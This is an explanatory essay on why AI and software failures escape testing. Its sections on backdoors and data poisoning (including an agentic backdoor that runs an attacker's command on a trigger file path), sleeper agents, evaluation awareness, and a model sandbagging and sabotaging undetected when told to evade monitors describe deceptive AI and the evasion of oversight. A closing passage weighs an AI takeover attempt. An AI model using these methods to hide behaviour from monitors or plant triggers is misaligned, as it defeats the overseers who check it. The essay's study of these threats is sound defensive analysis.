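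The check takes up a smaller share of the computation as matrices grow. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes about n² multiplications and 3n² additions. For n = 4,096, the check is less than 0.1% of the arithmetic, although moving the data takes extra time. In Lei and colleagues' tests, checksums and other checks together slowed training by about 1.6% to 2.4%. In production they checked only a sample of the multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%.

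The main difficulty is rounding, which makes the totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this can hide real errors. Lei and colleagues found that the smallest detectable error was about 10,000 times larger when the totals were based on bfloat16 results than when they were based on the more precise numbers inside the GPU.

Checksums also miss errors outside the multiplications they cover. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and could not detect errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect the defects were in other circuits.

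Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Lei and colleagues compare the two versions, which lets them check more of the calculation. The comparison adds little overhead, and it detected 12 of the 18 incidents.

But a chip that makes the same mistake both times will pass this test, which may partly explain why Lei and colleagues report only erratic faults. Zheng and colleagues compared different GPUs and found some that failed on every replay.

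The protection in TrainSDC has a similar limit, because Xia and colleagues tested it only with injected transient errors, which do not recur when the chip repeats a calculation. Lei and colleagues traced every incident they found to a lasting defect. TrainSDC calculates the queries and keys twice, checks for unusual changes in size elsewhere, and scales up the gradients so that a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it. In the tests, it kept training close to normal and added 1.7% to the running time of one model and 6.8% to that of another.

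### Voting between devices

Running the same computation on different chips and comparing the results catches consistent errors as well as erratic ones. A mismatch between two chips reveals an error, but not which chip made it. With three chips, the majority answer is usually right. Tung and colleagues say that detecting errors this way takes twice the normal computation and correcting them takes three times, which is far too much for most training.

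Ma and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation. In large training runs, many groups of machines hold copies of the same model and process different data. One extra group could repeat the work of a different group at each step and compare gradients. With 100 groups, this adds about 1% to the computation but checks each group in only about one step in 100. If a faulty group makes an error in one step in 100, the extra group would take about 10,000 steps on average to catch an error. Meta describes a similar method, which repeats randomly chosen steps on spare machines.

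Voting works better against defective chips than against software bugs. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs, but two worn chips are unlikely to have the same defect in the same place. Voting gives no protection against a mistake in the chip's design, because every copy shares it.

The cost matters less when a model is in use and each decision is important. A clinic could score every mammogram on two machines and repeat the calculation whenever the scores differed. This would double a computing bill that is probably small compared with the cost of taking and reading the images. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users would pay much more to double its computing, so it might check only a sample of answers. A rare error could then reach many users before a check caught it.

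## Failures that appear only outside tests

Some defective chips pass every test and then fail in use because the tests never recreate the conditions that cause the error. An AI system can also pass its tests and then fail in use, either because someone planted a behaviour with a trigger that no tester knows or because the system detects signs of a test and behaves differently. Running more of the same tests helps very little in either case.

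### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves that the company can hide such a backdoor from every test that runs in a practical amount of time. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

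The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The company adds code to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and checks whether another part is a valid signature for it. If it is, the code overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as normal.

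A tester who can only submit applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. If one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid, a tester who had tried a billion applications a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who reads the classifier's code might spot the signature check but still could not produce an input that would pass it.

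The second version hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It covers a simple kind of network, in which training never adjusts the random weights of the first layer:

answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application as a list of numbers, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The company draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a circle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and so of the whole sum.

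Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. A similar construction for another network with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that it is infeasible to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph.

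The theorem depends on cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved, though most experts believe them. The second version does not cover networks whose layers are all trained, such as language models. Goldwasser and colleagues don't know whether its backdoor would survive further training. That backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key.

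The theorem also doesn't rule out protecting against a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training. It could also add noise to every application, as in randomised smoothing, to cancel any change much smaller than the noise. But a company that knew the noise level could build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

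Many attackers cannot alter a model's parameters or random numbers and can only add examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such attacks cannot achieve the same secrecy if the trigger enters training only through the examples' labels. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach a model the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training to obtain a detector. Experiments on four language models supported this result. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and may have none before the first attack.

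### Planted behaviours and safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove backdoors from language models. They trained "sleeper agents", including one that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such behaviours could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

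Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to the kinds of input used in that training, so it is unlikely to change the response to a trigger that never appears there. The experiment doesn't show that such behaviours arise without anyone planting them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later tested how many documents an outsider would have to plant, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

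This matters because developers had reason to hope that a larger dataset would dilute the poisoned data. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

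Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was an ordinary file path that could occur naturally on the target's machines. When it appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. This measure can make an attack look more reliable than it is, since an agent with an 8% chance of running the command on each attempt would score about 93%, but an agent that works all day does give an attacker many attempts.

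Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they never ran the command on a standard set of requests without the trigger. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 10.5%. The training data contained about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attack still sometimes succeeded when only 0.0005% of the training data, about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned.

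Safety training does sometimes work. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean data about which answers people prefer deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public dataset, but their backdoor was almost unaffected, possibly because the dataset is about harmful conversation. That is relevant to a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but has little to do with which commands an agent should run.

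The evidence on model size is mixed too. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for poison that makes a model favour one name over another without any trigger. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Ordinary inputs reveal this kind of bias, so later training can correct it, but they don't reveal a behaviour that needs a trigger. All these models are small by current standards, so the trends may not hold for the largest ones.

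### Looking for backdoors inside a model

A defender with access to a model's parameters can look at its activations as well as its answers. One simple tool is a linear probe, which finds a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input. The probe's score for a new input is

score = h · u

where h is the list of activations and u is the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues applied such probes to the 2024 sleeper agents. The probes could tell when a model was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

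A probe of this kind raises an alarm when the trigger appears, so it is most useful while the model is in use. Finding the trigger beforehand is harder. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searches for text related to a hidden trigger. For a model whose trigger was a specially marked form of the word "deployment", the search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they could help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

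Being able to detect a trigger also doesn't guarantee being able to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly but had no control over the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

These results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. A method that finds those may miss one designed to evade it, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for at least some networks, no efficient method can find every backdoor.

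### Evaluation awareness

Even without a planted trigger, a model can behave differently in tests if it can tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company with no history or a password left in an obvious place.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count even a hedged remark, such as "this might be a test", but count a mention of the model's guidelines only if the model connects it to being tested. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

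Probes can detect some information that the text leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). But the probe may be picking up a difference in style or subject, and the model may not use the information.

Neither measure shows that awareness changes what a model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Metagaming is written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

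Several companies have reported evaluation awareness in their models. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised tests, according to Nolan's Fortune article *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). The model told testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests of that model can show.

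Such figures may be higher partly because the tests are less realistic or because the model writes about them more openly in its reasoning.

### What test results can then predict

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of tasks that it takes for tests and on 1% of tasks that it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = about 0.11%

If it mistakes 2% of real tasks for tests, its failure rate in use is

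0.02 × 0.01% + 0.98 × 1% = about 0.98%

The real rate is nine times the measured one. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be 0.01% however badly it behaved in use, and a million more tests would only make that estimate more precise. The rule of three fails here because the tests no longer sample the model's behaviour in use.

A model that can tell tests from real use may still behave the same way in both, in which case there is no gap. A model can also behave worse in tests than in real use, since it may be more reckless if it believes it is in a simulation. In the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models were connected to the internet.

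A good test result can be hard to interpret. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult security puzzles and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or it may have recognised that the shortcut was a test. OpenAI built the test without training on similar ones, which makes it less likely that Astra simply learned to pass this kind of test. But OpenAI warns that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game companies' alignment tests, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human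 control.

The problem affects companies' overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic bases the rating on tests, as well as its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and its safeguards. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

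In October the independent evaluation group METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The three reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access to information described in Anthropic's later announcement about independent evaluators. METR expects future reviews to have different terms. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

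Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore examine Anthropic's argument but not the test records behind it. If the models had behaved better because they recognised the tests, the report would contain the same favourable results, and readers would have little way to tell how much that recognition had improved them.

### Ways to catch what tests miss

**More realistic tests** give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. Such a simulation can catch misbehaviour that comes up in everyday work, but not a backdoor whose trigger, such as next year's date, is absent from past tasks. OpenAI also warns that outside users' work differs from its staff's. It identified misbehaviour by reading the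 models' reasoning, but according to its system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour going undetected, though Astra also did better in tests that judged its actions.

**Reading a model's internal states** can reveal that it has recognised a test even if its output doesn't mention it. Testers could then set those results aside, or compare the model's behaviour when the signal of recognition is strong and when it is weak. The same methods can flag a planted behaviour as it starts. They require access to the model's parameters, which most outside testers don't have.

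**Staged release** lets developers watch real use while few people depend on the model. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted that use for an initial period before making the model more widely available to staff. A trial period like this can catch fairly common failures whose damage is reversible. It is probably too short to reveal very rare failures, and it cannot reveal failures triggered only by conditions on customers' machines.

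**Monitoring in use** is the only one of these methods still running when an unknown trigger appears. OpenAI monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra can operate tools, and its internal system alerts people who can stop a task. A monitor can catch a failure that nobody predicted if the failure looks wrong. It may miss subtly bad advice, and an alert may come too late if an agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

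A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being informative. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. Monitors that looked only at actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Actions are also easier to restrict in advance. An agent that cannot run programs downloaded from unknown addresses could not have carried out the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, even if no one had discovered the trigger.

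## Surveys of software bugs and why large systems contain them

A program can contain a bug that is rarely triggered, even if nobody planted it. Programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, and testing mostly removes the ones that cause frequent failures. Large programs therefore go into use with many bugs still in them.

The usual measure is defect density, the number of bugs per thousand lines of code. In a programmers' discussion group, one participant recalled seeing one bug per thousand lines described as the industry norm. In reply, Rogers summarised a 1986 paper by Herbert and Myron Hecht, who found 20 per thousand lines in several large systems. Testing would normally find 90% of these, leaving two. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* found 45 faults in 27 short programs. The programs had between 327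 and 1,004 lines, so the density was between 1.7 and 5.1 faults per thousand lines.

The table also includes two operating-system kernels in which researchers found bugs while proving the code correct.

| Software | When people counted the bugs | Bugs per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Large systems in the Hechts' paper | Before testing | 20 |
| | After testing | 2 |
| seL4 kernel | During the proof, after light testing | 17 |
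| Knight and Leveson's programs | After each program had passed 200 tests | 1.7 to 5.1 |
| xv6 teaching kernel | During the proof, after years of use | 1.5 |

The figures vary widely partly because the methods differ. A proof can expose bugs that no test would trigger, whereas Knight and Leveson counted only faults that caused a failure in their tests. The Hechts' figures are old and second-hand. Bug density is also a poor guide to how often a program fails, since one bug may cause a failure every day and another never. In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, Fenton and Neil call the relationship between defects and failures unknown.

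### A million lines of code

Bugs can also arise where two parts of a program meet. A program of a million lines might have 1,000 parts of 1,000 lines each, which makes 499,500 possible pairs. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Good designers prevent most parts from affecting each other, so bugs need not multiply that fast. But even 30 settings that users can turn on or off have more than a billion combinations, and testers can try only a few of them. Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems are in the connections between components. Bug densities measured in short programs may therefore be too low for large ones.

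At one bug per thousand lines, the million-line program has 1,000 bugs. Suppose that 100 of them each cause a failure in one run in 1,000, another 100 in one run in 10,000, and so on through ten groups, down to one run in a trillion. Testers run the program on typical inputs and repair every bug that causes a failure. A bug that causes a failure in a share E of runs has a chance of about e^(−E × t) of remaining after t runs.

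| Test runs | Bugs left | Failures after the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | One run in 10 |
| 1 million | 626 | One run in 21,000 |
| 10 million | 526 | One run in 213,000 |
| 100 million | 426 | One run in 2.1 million |

Each tenfold increase in testing makes the program ten times as reliable but removes only 100 more bugs. After 100 million runs, more than 40% of the original bugs are still there.

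The even spread of rates is an assumption, but Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that most large systems behave in roughly this way. After t tests, a bug's expected contribution to the failure rate is E × e^(−E × t). This is largest when E equals 1/t, so most of the remaining failures come from bugs that testing has only just begun to find. In a system with many bugs of different rates, the total comes to about

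failure rate = k/t

where k is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and the range of the tests. The formula fits measurements from IBM's mainframe software.

Brady and colleagues also show that debugging removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests, which they call a version of Murphy's law. Bugs outside the tested area all survive. In their experience, a second tester often finds important bugs quickly in software that the first tester could hardly make fail. The same can happen when customers start using a program in a new way.

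### Adams's study of IBM software

The IBM measurements come from a 1984 study by Edward Adams. Littlewood and Strigini took from it their figure that about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A company that tested such software on 100 machines for a year would have about a 2% chance of hitting any particular one of these bugs. If 10,000 customers then ran it continuously, each bug would cause about two failures a year among them.

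Adams studied whether customers should install every repair IBM issued. Most of the benefit came from repairing a few bugs that caused frequent failures, and users found those early. Once the software had been in use for a long time, a typical customer did better to install a repair only after the bug caused trouble, because a repair can introduce new mistakes.

Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine use. Without usage data, nobody can tell whether a bug appeared late because it was rare or because few people were running the program.

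Newer records show that bugs can still last a long time. The Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* plots how long 2,860 security flaws survived in Linux, a widely used operating system. The number still present fell fastest in the first 1,000 days, then slowly for more than 16 years. The data include only flaws that people found and fixed, so they cannot show how many older ones remain.

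### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Voting between separately written programs, a method called N-version programming, works best if the programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in a 1986 experiment by having 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two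 cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine changes very slowly near 0°, so to five decimal places the cosines of 0° and 0.1° are both 1.00000. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle they form could be either 0° or 180°.

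Knight and Leveson think the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem, not from flaws in the specification. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result came from one small problem and might not apply to others.

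AI has made the experiment much cheaper to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 23 AI models working in five coding systems. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so they blame the specification more than Knight and Leveson did.

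The AI programs failed an average of 387 times per million cases, compared with 702 for the students' programs. Later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, according to The Shape of Code, so the comparison does not show that AI writes more reliable code than professionals.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the majority answer was wrong 131 times per million on average, about a third of the rate for a single program. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one per million. Voting between AI-written programs is therefore an easy way to reduce errors, but it reduces them far less than it would if failures were independent.

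### Why learning systems hide bugs

During training, a network can adapt to a mistake in the code. Suppose a bug halves the brightness of every image the network receives. The network learns to work with dark images and scores well, because the test images pass through the same faulty code. The bug causes trouble only when someone runs the network in another program that reads the brightness correctly.

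The results of learning systems also vary for harmless reasons, such as the random seed. Suppose a bug lowers a language model's accuracy from 80% to 79%. If developers test the old and new versions on 1,000 questions each, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 1.8 points, so the drop looks like chance variation. They would need about 13,000 questions per version before a one-point drop stood out.

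Many cases also lack an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. Nobody knows in advance what loss a new training run should reach, and a request for advice has no single right answer. Developers who see a disappointing result may therefore conclude that the model is weak when the cause is a bug in the code.

*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug of this kind in gradient accumulation, a technique that splits a batch of training data too big for the computer's memory into smaller groups and adds up their gradients. Several software libraries did this incorrectly, which silently reduced the quality of many models over several years.

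### Surveys of bugs in AI software

Researchers have studied these bugs by reading the public records in which developers report and fix them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, examined five popular inference engines, the programs that run a trained language model and return its answers. They randomly sampled resolved bug reports from each engine and removed those that did not describe a real bug, which left 929. Two people sorted the bugs by symptom and cause, and their separate classifications agreed closely.

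More than 35% of the bugs did not cause a crash. Some produced wrong output, and others made the engine slow or unresponsive. Liu and colleagues list five warning signs that a tester can look for without knowing the right answer: garbled characters, incoherent text, different answers to the same input, unusual length and repeated phrases. A wrong answer that is fluent and consistent would show none of these signs.

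Jiang and colleagues studied bug fixes instead of bug reports. They searched 6,204 changes that developers made in 2024 to two libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, and found 313 that fixed bugs. Crashes were the most common symptom, at 57% of the bugs in Transformers and 47% in vLLM. Another 37% in Transformers and 43% in vLLM gave wrong results without crashing. The most common cause was API misuse, which means calling other software incorrectly, for instance with an unsuitable combination of options.

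They also examined the libraries' 7,748 tests and ran them on the buggy code. The tests missed most of the bugs. In 32% of those cases, no test ran the relevant part of the program. In 42%, a test ran it but not with an input that would reveal the bug. In the other 26%, the test did not check the result well enough. More tests of the existing kind could catch many of the bugs in the first two groups, but catching those in the third requires better ways to recognise a wrong answer.

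Software that spreads work over many GPUs can fail in additional ways, for example by sending data to the wrong machine. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 resolved bugs in three such frameworks. Nine were in Megatron-LM and the rest were in DeepSpeed and Colossal-AI. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong results and failed installations.

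Developers fixed 48% of these bugs by changing ten lines or fewer, while 20% took more than 50 lines. Finding the cause of a bug can be much harder than fixing it. Almost every type of cause could produce a crash, a wrong result or poor performance, so the symptom did little to narrow down the cause, and reproducing a failure may require a large cluster.

All three surveys cover bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. A crash is hard to miss, but a small loss of accuracy may never lead to a report. The true share of silent bugs is therefore probably higher than in the surveys.

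### Diagnosing silent errors

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied bugs that make a model's answers worse without producing an error message. They searched the records of two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", and analysed 70 resolved cases. In 44% of cases, the largest group, the answers looked normal but scored lower on standard tests. Causes ranged from mistakes in the engine's main code to rounding. Because the researchers selected for such bugs, the study does not show how common they are among all bugs.

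A bug in vLLM reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a test of common sense. When a user asked for the cost of a meal, the faulty version correctly worked out prices of $15, $3 and $2, then added them as 15 + 15 + 15. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding a mistake in the code that limits how much earlier text the model can use.

Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, automates a method that developers already used in about half of the cases. It runs the same model in the suspect engine and in a slower, trusted one, then compares the intermediate results. An AI agent works out which parts of the two programs correspond. Small differences are normal because the engines round differently, so Ekka calculates

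error ratio = suspect engine's error / trusted engine's error

Each engine's error is its distance from a high-precision calculation. If the trusted engine is off by 0.010 and the suspect one by 0.012, the ratio of their errors is 1.2, and the difference is probably due to rounding. If the suspect engine is off by 0.5, the ratio is 50. Ekka reports the earliest part of the model at which the ratio rises and stays high. In tests on 17 real errors, it identified the cause on the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 each. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the engines' developers confirmed.

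### How OpGuard compares training runs

Training runs are harder to check because a small error at one step affects every later step. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at ByteDance in which a warning appeared after more than 3,000 steps of a run on about a thousand GPUs. Engineers spent five days repeating the training with different settings and made no progress.

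The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few rows in a table of numbers that represent words, and only when certain words occurred together. At the step where the faulty run first departed from a correct one, the loss was more than 4 and differed by only 0.00001, too little to see on a graph.

OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run that should perform the same calculation, such as a run of an older version of the software. It looks for the first place where the two differ by even one bit.

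The engineers first remove harmless differences by giving both runs the same data and random seeds and fixing the order of additions. OpGuard then picks points in the calculation that exist in every version of the software, such as the end of each attention block. At each point it reduces the numbers to a short fingerprint, because storing all of them would take far too much space. It then compares the two runs' fingerprints in order to find the first pair that does not match. The fault must lie between that point and the last matching one.

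Engineers often compare runs with a tolerance instead, treating numbers as equal if they are close enough. But a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one part of a model and a sign of a serious bug in another. An exact comparison needs no tolerance. The method resembles ByteDance's replay system for finding defective chips. OpGuard has also detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption.

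In eight months of use, OpGuard helped diagnose 20 bugs, 11 of which had resisted earlier attempts, and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. But it depends on a good reference run, because if both runs contain the same mistake, all their fingerprints match. It also cannot show whether the calculation itself was sensible.

### AI bug-finding in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of bugs that people find. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI.

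Many of the bugs were already there, so these numbers do not mean that software suddenly became worse. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so when the number of vulnerabilities doubled, the number exploited also about doubled.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count from a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

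The delay matters more for vulnerabilities than for the bugs Adams studied. A customer could reasonably ignore a bug that would appear by chance once in 5,000 years, but an attacker who knows what triggers such a bug can set it off at once. AI makes rare triggers easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

### The "buggy mess" argument

Some people conclude from the history of software that the first general AI will be "a buggy mess", and so less dangerous than many fear. They expect developers to fix the flaws that affect the AI's intended work and leave the others. Nobody would test the political skills of an AI built to run a factory, for example. An attempt to take over the world would involve many steps the AI had never practised, so it would probably make a mistake that gave it away. People could then learn from the failed attempt.

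The argument depends on whether the AI could recover from its mistakes. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, succeeds 36% of the time. If the AI can notice each failure and retry that step once, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. Critics add that a capable AI might know its own weaknesses and avoid risky steps until it had overcome them, and that developers would keep improving it after the first version.

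They also point out that Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. Defenders of the argument reply that a Go program can practise against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars, which have to cope with rare events on real roads, took much longer than expected, and defenders think seizing power would be more like driving than Go.

Another objection is that the argument treats crashes, false beliefs and wrong goals as one thing. A crash stops an AI, and a false belief may ruin its plans, so either could make a hostile AI easier to defeat. But an AI with a wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, may have no trouble carrying out its plans. If "bugs" include wrong goals, a buggier AI could be more dangerous.

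The software record also supports the argument less than it first appears to. The million-line program in the earlier example still has 626 bugs after a million test runs, yet it fails only once in 21,000 runs. A system can therefore have many bugs and still work well at tasks its developers have tested thoroughly. The more a takeover differed from those tasks, the more protection the remaining bugs would offer. An AI that companies had trained to plan, persuade people and find security flaws would already have practised much of what a takeover requires.

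## Reports of failures in deployed systems

Detailed reports of single failures can show how a particular fault reached users and why nobody caught it sooner. Surveys of bugs show which mistakes are common but leave out this history.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the bugs to the systems that run the models, not to the models themselves.

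| Bug | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 12 September |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how engineers spread traffic between servers misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

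If each misrouted answer were 10 percentage points less likely to be right, a model that normally scores 80% would score only 0.08 points lower. Testers would need about 2 million questions per version to tell that drop from chance.

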